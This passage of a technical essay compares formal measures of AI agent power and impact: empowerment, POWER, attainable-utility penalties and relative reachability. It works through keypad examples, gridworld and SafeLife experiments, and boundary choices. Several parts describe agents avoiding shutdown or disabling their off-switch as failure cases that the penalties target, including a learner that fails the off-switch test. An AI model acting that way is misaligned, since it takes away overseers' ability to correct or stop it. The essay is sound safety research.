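Limited computation can lower the estimate too, even when the model is perfect. In their 2014 paper, Salge and colleagues save time by simulating a random sample of action sequences and counting the different results. In tests with ten possible results, well under 50 samples gave a good estimate when all ten were equally common, but uneven cases took more. The estimates rose toward the true value as samples were added. The keypad is a very uneven case. An agent that tries 100 random codes in a perfect simulation of the door has only about a 10% chance of hitting the right one. Otherwise, it will conclude that the door can't open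 and that its empowerment is zero.

In *Variational Intrinsic Control*, Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) argue that empowerment should describe the agent. They want it to cover the options an agent knows how to use, because possibilities it can't learn to exploit are of no use to it. An option here is a policy with a rule for when to stop. Their method trains an agent to reach varied final states, while a second component predicts from the final state which option the agent chose. More accurate predictions give a higher estimate of empowerment. The estimate never exceeds the true mutual information between the agent's current options and the final states, at least when the averages used to compute it are exact.

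In one experiment, an agent moved around a six-by-six grid containing blocks that it could push. It first learned to reach different cells and later to move the blocks. With three blocks, its estimated empowerment eventually averaged about 10.2 bits, equivalent to roughly 1,200 reachable states. The rules of the grid stayed the same, so the increase must come from learning, though some of it may reflect improvement in the second component rather than in the agent's control. Gregor and colleagues say, however, that an agent should head for states where it expects to have the most control after it has learned, rather than settle for those that suit its present skills.

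### Acting blind and reacting

In the n-step definition, called open-loop empowerment, the agent chooses its whole sequence of actions in advance and observes the result only at the end. In the closed-loop version, the agent can respond to what it sees along the way.

Suppose a door has a screen and two buttons, one on the left and one on the right. When the agent touches the screen, an arrow appears, pointing left or right at random. Pressing the button on that side opens the door for good, and pressing the other one jams it. An agent that must choose its actions before seeing the arrow has an even chance of opening the door whichever button it picks, so its open-loop empowerment over the two steps is zero. An agent that can look first can either press the button the arrow points to, which always opens the door, or press the other one, which always jams it, so its closed-loop empowerment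 is 1 bit.

Salge and colleagues expected closed-loop calculations to make little difference in most scenarios. They make no difference in a deterministic world, where an agent that knows its starting state can predict everything it will observe. Gregor and colleagues found large differences in noisy worlds. In their "dangerous" grid, only left and right moves are safe on half the cells and only up and down moves on the other half, with the two kinds of cell alternating like the squares of a chessboard. A wrong move sends the agent to a corner where it is likely to be stuck for a long time. Safe moves sometimes fail, so an agent that has committed to a sequence soon loses track of which kind of cell it is on. Open-loop empowerment is therefore low in the open square and falls as the sequences get longer, and an agent guided by it prefers to stay in a narrow corridor off to the side. A closed-loop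 agent, which observes its position as it moves, can cross the square safely.

They also trained open-loop and closed-loop agents on ordinary grids where random pushes knock the agent off course. In the largest, a 25-by-25 grid divided into four rooms, the open-loop agent could reliably reach the equivalent of 4.7 different states in 25 steps, and the closed-loop agent 45.9. They note that people can walk or drive around a city quite safely, but anyone who fixed every movement in advance would soon be hit by a car.

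Closed-loop empowerment is still a maximum, but over all rules for reacting. These include the rule "press the side the arrow points to", even for an agent that will never work out what the arrow means. The agent's sensors now guide its actions as well as register the results, but its skill still has no effect on the theoretical value. The figures of 4.7 and 45.9, however, come from trained agents, so they partly reflect what those agents had learned.

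Later definitions build reactions into the formula. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) traces the change to Philippe Capdepuy, who replaced mutual information with directed information. Directed information adds up, over all time steps, the information that the actions so far provide about the next observation beyond what earlier observations provide. In *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation* (2025), Tiomkin, Salge and Polani developed another version that accounts for feedback and reported that it was more robust in noisy environments.

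Abel and colleagues give the most general version in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025). They pair empowerment with plasticity, the influence of an agent's observations on its actions, and prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment. Their definition takes the maximum over a stated set of agents, so the choice of set determines how much the measure depends on an agent's skill. If the set contains every possible agent, empowerment at the keypad is 1 bit, as before. If it contains only an agent that guesses uniformly, empowerment is 0.011 bits.

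### The comparison with POWER

Turner and colleagues argue in an appendix that empowerment can give counterintuitive results about control over the future. They object that one must choose the horizon n arbitrarily, without regard to the agent's discount rate. The choice matters. At the centre of a locked room three cells wide, 1-step empowerment is the same as in an open field. In a maze of 100 connected cells, 100-step empowerment is log₂ 100 everywhere, because the agent can get from any cell to any other. Intermediate horizons can be more informative. Klyubin and colleagues found that cells with high 10-step empowerment in such a maze tended to have the shortest average distance to all the others. But empowerment with any finite horizon leaves out whatever lies just beyond that horizon.

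Empowerment may never converge as the horizon n grows. Suppose a guard starts in a hallway and must step into one of two side rooms, then back into the hallway, and so on. Empowerment is 1 bit when n is odd, because the guard can end in either room, and zero when n is even, because the guard always ends in the hallway. It alternates in the same way in Turner and colleagues' own example. In the guard example, POWER with uniform rewards converges to 7/12 as γ approaches 1.

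They also show that two states can have equal empowerment at every horizon even though one gives more control. Suppose a traveller takes either the coast road or the mountain road on the first day and settles in one of two cities on the second. In one country, the coast road leads only to the northern city and the mountain road only to the southern one. In the other, each road leads to both cities. The table compares the two countries, using independent uniform rewards for POWER.

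| | Empowerment after 1 day | Empowerment after 2 days | Capacity over whole routes | POWER at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each road leads to one city | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.62 |
| Each road leads to both cities | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits | 0.67 |

In the second country, the traveller can choose the better road and the better city independently. Empowerment does not capture this independence because it is calculated for only one moment at a time.

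The fourth column shows the obvious fix, measuring capacity from actions to the whole sequence of later states. Turner and colleagues suggest this themselves, and Klyubin and colleagues had already written in 2005 that the full series of sensor readings could replace the last one. *The Journey is the Reward* (2019) applies the idea in a learning method that treats two paths as different even if they end in the same place. At the keypad, there are still only two possible sequences, so both agents still score 1 bit.

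Counting whole paths can also reward pointless variety. A prisoner whose cell has two squares can stay put or cross over at every step, which allows 2ⁿ different paths over n steps and therefore n bits. After ten steps the prisoner scores 10 bits, while someone who can choose once among 1,000 permanent careers scores log₂ 1,000, or 9.97. Turner and colleagues' version avoids this because it considers only policies that make the same choice whenever the agent is in the same state. The prisoner then has three possible paths (stay, cross once, or keep crossing) and scores 1.58 bits over any horizon of two or more steps.

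## Attainable-utility measures: change in what an agent could achieve

Attainable-utility measures assign a number to an action, rather than to a position as POWER and empowerment do, based on how much the action changes what an agent could achieve. Researchers developed them to discourage side effects, meaning damage that an agent does because its designers never told it not to. Designers can easily reward a factory robot for assembling widgets, but they can't list everything it should leave intact.

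*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) treats reward design as a repeated game in which designers give an agent a reward function, see what it does and correct their mistakes. A robot that goes to the wrong place does little harm, because the designers can redirect it. But if it breaks expensive equipment, a better reward function won't repair the damage. The agent should therefore stay able to pursue the correct goal. Because nobody has specified that goal yet, Turner and colleagues have the agent preserve its ability to pursue a set of other goals, on the theory that whatever interferes with many goals will usually interfere with the correct one too. Spilled paint, for example, interferes with every goal that requires a clean floor.

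### The penalty

The attainable utility of a goal is its optimal value from a given state. (POWER is an average of attainable utilities, rescaled.) To compare actions, we need the value of an action as well as of a state. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then pursuing the goal as well as possible. The designer chooses some auxiliary goals, numbered i, and the agent must have an action ∅, the "no-op", that does nothing. The penalty for an action is

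Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Its size depends on the units of reward, so Turner and colleagues usually divide it by the total value available after doing nothing for a step:

Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The agent then maximises its task reward R minus the scaled penalty:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

A higher λ makes the agent more cautious. AUP stands for attainable utility preservation, the name of the method.

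Suppose the agent at the keypad can also stand still, and the only auxiliary goal is to have the door open. At γ = 0.9, entering the right code is worth 9. Standing still delays that by a step, so it is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The penalty is |9 − 8.1| = 0.9 for the right code and |0 − 8.1| = 8.1 for a wrong one. If we add the goal of having the door jammed, every code incurs a penalty of 9, because each one achieves one goal and rules out the other. The choice of auxiliary goals therefore matters as much as the reward distribution does in POWER.

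The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses so that it discourages an agent from avoiding shutdown. If the agent foresees that its designers are about to switch it off, hiding from them would leave it better able to pursue almost any goal than doing nothing would. A penalty on losses alone would not apply to this gain.

### Relative reachability

An older measure asks which states an agent can still reach. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted to improve on methods that checked only whether the agent could get back to a particular state. Those methods impose the maximum penalty for anything irreversible, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all states:

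d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the agent's current state, s′ is the state used for comparison, and |S| is the number of states. R(s; x) is the highest probability with which any policy would get the agent from s to x. (A discounted version also takes account of how long the journey takes.)

The reachability of a state x is the optimal value for a goal that gives a reward of 1 the first time the agent reaches x and 0 otherwise. Relative reachability is therefore a special case of AUP that uses one such goal for each state and penalizes only losses in value.

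At the keypad, entering any code makes two of the three states unreachable, so relative reachability without discounting is 2/3. The value is the same for the informed agent and the guesser because this measure also assumes the best policy.

Krakovna and colleagues also explain why a penalty on lost empowerment wouldn't have the same effect as one based on relative reachability. If an agent destroys a dish of sushi and puts a vase in its place, the agent may be able to reach as many states as before, so its empowerment may not change. Relative reachability counts the loss of every state that contained the sushi.

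### Compared with what?

Both measures need a baseline, a state with which to compare the result of an action. Using the starting state as the baseline penalizes the agent for changes it didn't cause. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test environments, a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry customer. Agents trained with this baseline and either measure took the sushi off the belt, because once the customer eats it, nobody can restore the starting state.

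Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted solves this problem but creates another. Suppose an agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a conveyor belt. The vase breaks in the comparison world, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase is intact. After collecting its reward, the agent can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break.

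Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. It compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, which is the Q(s, ∅) term in the penalty above. The agent receives the penalty once for rescuing the vase and gains nothing by undoing the rescue.

The stepwise baseline has problems too. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes an agent that opens the front door on its way to the shops. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. A penalty that includes future effects counts the vase against the agent when it opens the door, and closing the door afterwards doesn't reduce that penalty. Doing nothing can also be unsafe. Krakovna and colleagues point out that doing nothing in a car on a winding road leads to a crash, so compared with that outcome, the agent would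 receive no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats. The no-op is only a reference point for measuring impact, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) distinguishes it from a standard for judging how well an agent performs.

### Exact values and learned values

When the penalty is computed from exact optimal values, it describes the environment. The informed agent and the guesser get the same penalty for the same code, and cutting the wires changes the penalty for both.

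But programs usually have to learn these values. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) defines attainable utility as optimal value but uses a learned function in its place. *Conservative Agency* proves that, in small environments, the learned penalty converges to the exact one under standard assumptions, including endless exploration. Until it converges, the penalty also depends on what the agent has learned so far.

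Suppose a slip of paper next to the keypad shows the code, and reading it takes one step. With exact values, reading and standing still are both worth 8.1, because the agent could have entered the right code anyway. Reading therefore has no penalty. Now suppose the agent enters the code if it has read the slip and otherwise guesses a code at the next step. We can value each action by what this agent would earn, instead of what the best policy would earn.

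| First action | Penalty with exact values | Penalty with this agent's own values |
|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 0 |
| Read the slip | 0 | 8.09 |
| Enter the right code | 0.9 | 8.99 |
| Enter a wrong code | 8.1 | 0.008 |

The two columns give nearly opposite advice. By the agent's own values, jamming the door forever costs almost nothing, since it had little chance of getting in, while learning the code is a huge change. (For the penalty to register this, the state has to include whether the agent has read the slip.)

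The agent's forecast can differ from both columns. If it has no idea what the slip shows, it expects reading to make no difference. Its estimate of what it can get from the waiting state rises from 0.009 to 9 only after it reads the slip.

Turner's informal account of impact is closer to the second column. In the discussion under the 2019 blog post *Attainable Utility Theory*, he said that people feel impact when their beliefs about their chances of achieving their aims change. If someone's way to the goal of a maze is blocked, they feel a setback only after working out enough of the rules to realise it. A taxi driver who doesn't mind where the next passenger is going learns something from the address but feels no impact. Someone who badly wants to get through the door would feel an impact on reading the slip, though the exact penalty for reading it is zero.

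An agent's ignorance can also reduce its penalty for damage. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, the program began by treating all distinct states as unreachable from one another and added routes as the agent discovered them. Under this method, an agent that had never seen the door open would get a penalty of 1/3 for jamming the keypad, not 2/3. It would count the loss of the waiting state but not the loss of the open door, because it wouldn't know that it could have opened the door.

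### The gridworld experiments

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in 2019 on five gridworlds, which are small worlds made of square cells. The agent could move in four directions or do nothing, and an episode lasted at most 20 steps. In four of the worlds, the agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal cell. Depending on the world, it could push a crate irretrievably into a corner, bump into a person, disable its own off-switch, or block a pallet on its way to someone. In the fifth, it earned the reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and could then put the vase back. Each side effect took 2 points off a score hidden from the agent.

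By default, there were 30 auxiliary goals, each assigning every state a random reward between 0 and 1. One agent learned all its values by trial and error over 6,000 episodes and stored them in a table. Turner and colleagues averaged its performance over 50 trials. Most of the other agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world. Except for the relative-reachability agent, these planners reused the auxiliary values that the tabular agent had learned, so they didn't calculate the penalty from exact values either.

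| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, planner | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, tabular learner | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP planner, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP planner, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP planner, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
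| Relative reachability, planner | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Five random goals were enough. Turner and colleagues would have expected to need an enormous number if success at one goal were unrelated to success at another, because one of the goals would have had to resemble "don't have side effects" by chance. They took the result as evidence that optimal values for different goals rise and fall together. They also attributed AUP's advantage over relative reachability to its baseline and to counting gains, and expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it made the same two choices.

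The tabular learner failed the off-switch test because the effect of disabling the switch was delayed. The agent had two steps in which to disable it before shutdown. If the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, and γ = 0.996 as in the experiments, Turner and colleagues' formulas give a value of 250 for disabling the switch immediately and 249 for doing nothing for one step. The values are so close because the best policy for this goal would disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore only 1, whereas it would have been 250 if the comparison had been with an agent that really does get shut down. Taking the maximum over policies hid the effect because it meant assuming that the agent would go on to do what the penalty was supposed to discourage.

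The planners avoided this by simulating both branches further. In each simulation, the agent did nothing after the first action until the ninth step, and the planners compared the values at the end. This is close to swapping the agent, since the calculated penalty changed while the environment and the learned auxiliary values stayed the same. But the comparison also changed, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of better planning.

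### From gridworlds to SafeLife

These worlds had dozens of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much harder test of side effects and noted that AUP and relative reachability needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments. SafeLife is a game with billions of possible states, based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. An agent earns rewards for tasks such as creating grey cells in marked areas or removing red ones. Fragile green patterns bring no reward, and the side-effect score measures how far they end up from where they would have been without the agent.

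In the 2020 study, Turner and colleagues used just one auxiliary goal. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent learned a value function for this reward over the next million steps. The researchers then froze that function and trained the agent on its task with the penalty.

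They compared AUP with an agent trained by the same algorithm, PPO, without a penalty. On the easiest building task, AUP caused 27.8% as many side effects as that agent. On a version with more green cells, it caused 63% as many but earned less reward. When new cells also appeared at random, it caused 39% as many and earned 111% of the reward. On the task of removing red cells, it prevented only a quarter of the side effects. A crude penalty for any change from the starting state earned less reward than AUP on every task, but it prevented more side effects on the red-cell task and on the building task with more green cells.

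Using four or eight auxiliary goals made the results worse, which surprised Turner and colleagues because extra goals had helped in the gridworlds. Compressing the scene into more numbers also tended to increase side effects. The resulting goals were harder to learn, and Turner and colleagues presumed the agent had learned their values badly. The difficulty of learning a goal wouldn't matter if the agent had exact values, but it apparently mattered in SafeLife, so the penalty must have depended partly on the learner.

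However, neither study penalised agents for getting better at an auxiliary goal. Both terms in each difference came from the same learned value function, so the penalty applied only when an agent moved to a state where it could achieve more or less.

Skill at prediction can also raise the penalty. Lindner and colleagues note that an agent with a very accurate model of physics would foresee that almost anything it did would alter the world in countless small ways, including the weather. The penalty for every useful action could then be so high that the agent does nothing, while a worse predictor in the same environment keeps working. Making the agent predict less well wouldn't solve the problem, because it needs good predictions to avoid real harm. They also object to simulations in which the agent does nothing after its first action, because an agent that jumps can't then plan its landing.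 They suggest simulating the agent's current policy as one alternative, which would make the penalty depend directly on how the agent behaves.

### Whose ability?

Later papers reuse parts of the method with different inputs. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise inaction baseline but applies it to values that the agent estimates in imagined situations, and penalises only harmful changes. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the sum of absolute differences but replace the Q-values with scores from outside evaluators. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), on training tool-using agents to avoid harmful actions, cites relative reachability as background.

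Other recent papers question whose options the penalty protects. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) object that AUP and relative reachability measure what an AI's actions rule out from the AI's perspective, not what humans can still do. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) likewise says of AUP and a related method that "the futures they protect are the agent's own options".

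In the discussion of his 2019 post, Turner wrote that we want an AI to leave us able to get what we want. The AI's ability is a reasonable proxy for ours if we get what we want by redirecting the AI. A chapter of Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), explicitly models this case as a game in which a human tells the AI the real goal only later. The AI then has to achieve that goal, so the outcome depends on the AI's ability. That ability is a much weaker proxy for what people can do for themselves.

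Suppose an AI knows the keypad code and throws away the slip before a visitor has read it. If the only auxiliary goal is to have the door open, the AI pays nothing, because it can still open the door. The visitor's prospects fall from 8.1, the value of reading the slip and then entering the code, to 0.009. (A goal that rewarded keeping the slip intact would register the loss of the paper, but not what the visitor could have done with it.)

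A penalty on changes in an agent's own ability may not count the abilities of other systems. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) proposes protecting a supervisor's ability to intervene across many agents instead of a single agent's future options.

Measuring the visitor's attainable utility instead of the AI's would not alone capture the loss of the slip. With exact values, the visitor loses nothing either, because the right code is still among the 1,000 they could enter. The loss appears only if we also replace the best possible policy with what the visitor would actually do. Heitzig and Potham base their own measure on a model of how people behave.

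## How the action set, the state description and other agents change the number

POWER, empowerment and the attainable-utility penalties all start from a description of the environment. Whoever writes that description has to decide what counts as one action, which situations count as different states, and where the agent ends and its environment begins. These decisions can change an agent's score even when the agent has learned nothing and the environment itself has not changed.

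### What counts as one action

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, considered penalising agents for their empowerment to limit accidental damage. A cleaning robot with this penalty would avoid carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it never meant to use the water there. But they noted that empowerment measures precision of control more than total impact. An agent that can only press or not press a button that cuts the power to a million houses has just 1 bit of empowerment, because a choice between two actions can't convey more than that. If someone in the room writes down everything an agent does, its empowerment is as high as its action set allows, even if the notes matter to nobody. The penalty could also backfire, since an agent could reduce its empowerment by smashing a vase, which removes the option of breaking it later.

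With independent uniform rewards, POWER doesn't depend on the size of the blackout either. If the agent can leave the electricity on indefinitely or cut it permanently, there are two lasting outcomes and POWER is 2/3, the same as at the keypad. The million houses affect POWER only if the reward distribution gives them more weight than one house.

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues objected to the same proposal, arguing that empowerment is "inappropriately sensitive to the action encoding". They gave no example, and the criticism holds for some changes to the encoding but not others.

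Adding a duplicate action, one with exactly the same consequences as an existing action, changes neither empowerment nor POWER. The keypad's 999 wrong codes are duplicates of one another, so their number didn't affect either score. Turner and colleagues define POWER as a maximum over "visit distributions", each of which records how much discounted time a policy spends in each state, so two policies with the same visit distribution count as one.

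If a locksmith replaces the three-digit keypad with a four-digit one, a guesser's chance of getting in falls from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, but POWER is still 2/3 and empowerment is still 1 bit. Both measures ignore duplicate actions, such as entering any of the 9,999 wrong codes. This makes them robust to trivial changes in the action set, but they also leave out how hard the right action is to find.

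Bundling several steps into one action does change n-step empowerment. Entering a code has counted as one action so far. If each key press is an action instead, and the agent senses only the door, its empowerment is zero over one or two steps and 1 bit over three. The agent on Klyubin and colleagues' open grid has a 1-step empowerment of log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. If one action could be any walk of five steps, its 1-step empowerment would be 5.93 bits, the same as its 5-step empowerment when each action is a single step.

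The effect can be enormous. Suppose each of the million houses has its own switch on one large panel. If an action flips at most one switch, the agent's 1-step empowerment is log₂ 1,000,001, or about 20 bits. If an action sets the whole panel, it is a million bits. Turner and colleagues' charge is fair here if the two figures describe the same panel and the same operator. Measuring the horizon in seconds instead of steps would remove the discrepancy, as long as both descriptions let the agent do the same things in the same time. (Replacing a master switch with the panel is a different matter. The operator could then black out the city but spare the hospital, so a higher score reflects a real gain in control.)

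Bundling affects POWER too, because the discount rate applies once per step and the states between key presses have rewards of their own. In the keypad example, these effects disappear as γ approaches 1, as long as the agent can't stop halfway through a code.

### Splitting states

Whether two actions are duplicates depends on which states the modeller distinguishes. Suppose a printer next to the keypad prints whichever code the agent enters. If the state includes the printout and the agent can see it, each code leads to a different state. Empowerment rises from 1 bit to log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97 bits, and POWER with independent uniform rewards rises from 2/3 to 1,000/1,001. The guesser has this control too, because it can print any code, but it still has only one chance in 1,000 of opening the door.

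The score can also rise without new equipment if the modeller describes the states in more detail. So far, the state "open" has stood for everything beyond the door. Suppose the modeller now distinguishes 99 places outside, and the agent must choose one in the step after the door opens and then stay there. There are now 100 lasting outcomes, counting the jammed door, and the largest of 100 uniform draws averages 100/101. The table compares the two descriptions.

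| Quantity | One state outside | 99 places outside |
|---|---|---|
| POWER while waiting, as γ approaches 1 | 2/3 | 100/101 |
| Empowerment over one step | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Empowerment over two steps | 1 bit | 6.64 bits |
| Relative reachability lost by jamming the door | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Relative reachability lost by opening it | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| Guesser's chance of getting out | 0.001 | 0.001 |

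The two rows on relative reachability show that splitting states can also change which actions count as harmful. With three states, the penalties for opening and jamming the door are equal. With 102 states, jamming the door rules out 101 and opening it rules out two, so jamming incurs about fifty times the penalty. Amodei and colleagues warned that measures of impact might be very sensitive to how the state is described. Their example is a spinning fan, which could be described as a constant feature of a room or as a constant change.

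A modeller could just as well split the inside of the room into many states. If an agent behind a jammed door could settle in any of 99 spots, and "outside" were a single state, POWER would again approach 100/101, but jamming the door would now be the better choice for 99 goals in 100.

As with the 99 states of Dreamland, the split doesn't raise POWER if every goal rewards all the places equally. It also doesn't raise empowerment if the agent's sensors can't tell the places apart. The modeller has to decide which differences between outcomes count.

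In *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner disagrees that the modeller decides what counts as a separate state. Turner quotes a critic who imagines a student recording their every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the state includes the blog, every sequence of actions leads to a different state. The states then form a tree whose branches never rejoin, and the critic concludes that all states have equal POWER. Others had suggested to Turner that a state drawn as a single dead end could really be a million states that look alike to us.

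Turner once accepted this objection but now rejects it. A trained policy takes in observations and outputs actions, each in a particular format. These formats and the dynamics of the task together determine the MDP, at least if the observation contains everything that affects what happens next. In Pac-Man, for example, the observation may be the game screen. Saying that the "game over" screen is actually 5 googolplex different states is a false claim about the program's input format. If it were true, designers could in principle write reward functions that distinguished all those states, and most optimal policies would head straight for the ghost.

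This is a good answer for a program with a known input format, but it doesn't guarantee that the format tracks anything important. A camera in the locked room could produce a different picture for each of 99 patches of wall that the agent might look at, and these would be 99 different states under this encoding. The encoding also makes the state description partly a fact about the agent. Two robots at the same door, one with a camera and one with only a contact sensor on the door, would be in different MDPs and could have different POWER, although neither is a better planner.

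### Where the agent ends

Turner's answer depends on the agent and the world having a single identifiable interface. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their reinforcement learning textbook, Sutton and Barto point out that this boundary can be in different places for different purposes. As an exercise, they ask where it should be for someone driving a car, whose actions could be muscle twitches, movements of the pedals and steering wheel, turning forces on the tyres, or choices of where to go. They also ask whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these or whether the choice is free.

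The choice of action set determines whether a measure of power counts skill. Suppose a novice and an experienced driver sit in identical cars. If the actions are pedal and wheel movements, the drivers have the same POWER, because some sequence of movements would take either of them to the coast. If the actions are destinations, "drive to the coast" gets the experienced driver there but might end in a crash for the novice. The transition rule then differs between the drivers, and so does their POWER.

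We can compare the agents at the keypad exactly by listing what each can do deliberately, instead of listing 1,000 codes. The agent who knows the code can open the door or jam it. The agent who knows nothing about the code can only try one at random. An agent with two candidates can try one at random, which opens the door half the time, or enter a code it has ruled out, which always jams the door.

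| Agent | Actions are the 1,000 codes | Actions are what the agent can do deliberately |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the code | POWER 2/3, empowerment 1 bit | POWER 2/3, empowerment 1 bit |
| Has two candidates left | POWER 2/3, empowerment 1 bit | POWER 7/12, empowerment 0.32 bits |
| Has no idea | POWER 2/3, empowerment 1 bit | POWER 1/2, empowerment 0 bits |

Both formulas still take the maximum over all policies. The scores in the last column differ only because each agent's knowledge is built into its list of actions. This formally turns a capability into an affordance, since "open the door" is now one of the things the informed agent's situation makes possible. But whoever writes the list must already know what each agent can do, and the formula only summarises that information as a single number.

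Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can shift as an agent's control and understanding grow. This seems a natural way to describe learning, since a learner driver has to choose every movement of the clutch, while a practised driver can treat "change gear" as a single action. But if the action set grows with practice, we can't tell from a higher score whether the agent has improved or been given better equipment. The swap test therefore has to use a fixed list of bodily actions, such as finger movements on keys, so that any difference in skill is attributed to the agent.

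Sutton and Barto also allow purely mental actions, such as choosing what to think about. Thinking would then take time, but the measures would still not reflect an agent's limited ability to plan, because the maximum also ranges over sequences of thoughts. The measures would treat a person stuck on a Rubik's cube as if they happened to think of the right moves in the right order.

Tools and memory raise the same issue. Suppose the code is in a notebook that takes one step to read. If we count the notebook as part of the environment, it stays when we swap the agent, and any replacement that can read will open the door. If we count it as part of the agent's memory, it leaves with the agent, and a replacement has to guess. With an open door as the goal and γ = 0.9, the value of the replacement's own policy is 8.1 in the first case and 0.009 in the second.

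Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) generalise the point in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, arguing that nobody can say whether a system is an agent without first choosing a "reference frame". The frame specifies where the system's boundary is, what makes it the source of its own actions, which goals count as meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. They borrow Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. The stick can count as part of the person or the surroundings, depending on the activity.

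Their discussion of boundaries bears on measures of power. They take an example from N. Jiang, who considered a learning program that processes its observations with a neural network. The agent could be the whole network together with its random number generator, or only the last few layers, in which case the earlier layers belong to the environment. Jiang showed that quantities such as the optimal policy can change with this choice. The choice also complicates Turner's answer about Pac-Man. The states are game screens if the agent is the whole network, but if the agent is only the last layers, the states are the signals it receives from the earlier layers, and two screens that produce the same signal count as one state.

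Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, though their argument is philosophical and they leave a formal proof to later work. For measures of power, "arbitrary" seems too strong, because the choice can follow from what we want to know. The notebook belongs outside the agent if we want to know what the agent could still do after someone confiscated it, and inside if we want to know what the agent could do wherever it went with the notebook. Anyone reporting a score still needs to say where the boundary is, because the formula doesn't specify it.

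### Other agents

In a single-agent MDP, other people and machines are part of the transition rule. Suppose a guard behind the keypad door can permanently bolt it as soon as the agent enters the right code. If the guard always does so, POWER falls to 1/2 and empowerment to zero, as they do when the wires are cut. If the guard reacts only half the time, POWER is 7/12 and empowerment is 0.32 bits. Both scores therefore depend on how often the guard reacts, but still not on what the agent knows.

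A guard who follows a fixed habit fits this model, but other agents may have goals of their own. Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, a project that Turner supervised, extends POWER to games in which everyone moves once and at the same time. Each player first receives a goal at random, and a strategy says how the player acts for each goal it might receive. A player's POWER is

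POWER = E[max over own actions of (expected reward, given the other players' strategies)]

where E is the average over the player's possible goals. The other strategies stay fixed while the player's own action varies. Stavrianos illustrates this with a team project. A member has the most POWER if colleagues do whatever would serve that member's goal, and the least if they sabotage it. Turner explained in the discussion below the post that he had first thought of assuming the worst case, in which everyone else works against the player. He came to see the others' strategies as playing the role that the current state plays in an MDP.

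The main result concerns constant-sum games, where the players' rewards always add up to the same total C, so that one can gain only at another's expense. For any set of strategies,

sum of all players' POWER ≥ C

The two sides are equal exactly when the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. Each player's POWER is at least as high as the reward that player actually expects, and the expected rewards add up to C, so the sum of the players' POWER exceeds C whenever any player could have used a better strategy. Stavrianos gives the example of two beginners at chess. Both have the power to win, since perfect play would easily beat either of them, although only one can win the game.

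A game of hide-and-seek in a flat with two rooms shows how the scores depend on skill. The winner gets 1 and the loser 0, so C = 1, and each player has only one goal.

| Hider's strategy | Seeker's strategy | Who wins | Hider's POWER | Seeker's POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the kitchen | Always the kitchen | Seeker | 1 | 1 |
| Always the bedroom | Always the kitchen | Hider | 1 | 1 |
| Random room | Always the kitchen | Each half the time | 1 | 1/2 |
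| Random room | Random room | Each half the time | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Between the first row and the second, the hider goes from always losing to always winning, but neither player's POWER changes. A hider who always uses the bedroom is just as easy to beat if the seeker looks there. In the third row, the hider is unpredictable, which halves the seeker's POWER and leaves the hider's own at 1. Replacing a player with a better one therefore never changes that player's own POWER, and it reduces the rival's only if the replacement is harder to exploit.

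The players' combined POWER tends to fall as they improve, which Stavrianos acknowledges seems odd at first. In hide-and-seek, it falls from 2 to 1. The result makes sense if POWER describes the opportunities open to a player, because other players' mistakes are opportunities. If it described how strong the players are, it should rise as they improve.

Stavrianos also suspects that when all players have the same goal, their combined POWER is as high as it could be under any strategies. That can't be true in general, because players who share a goal may not act on it. If a heavy door opens only when two people push it and one of them never pushes, the other has no power to open it, even if both want it open.

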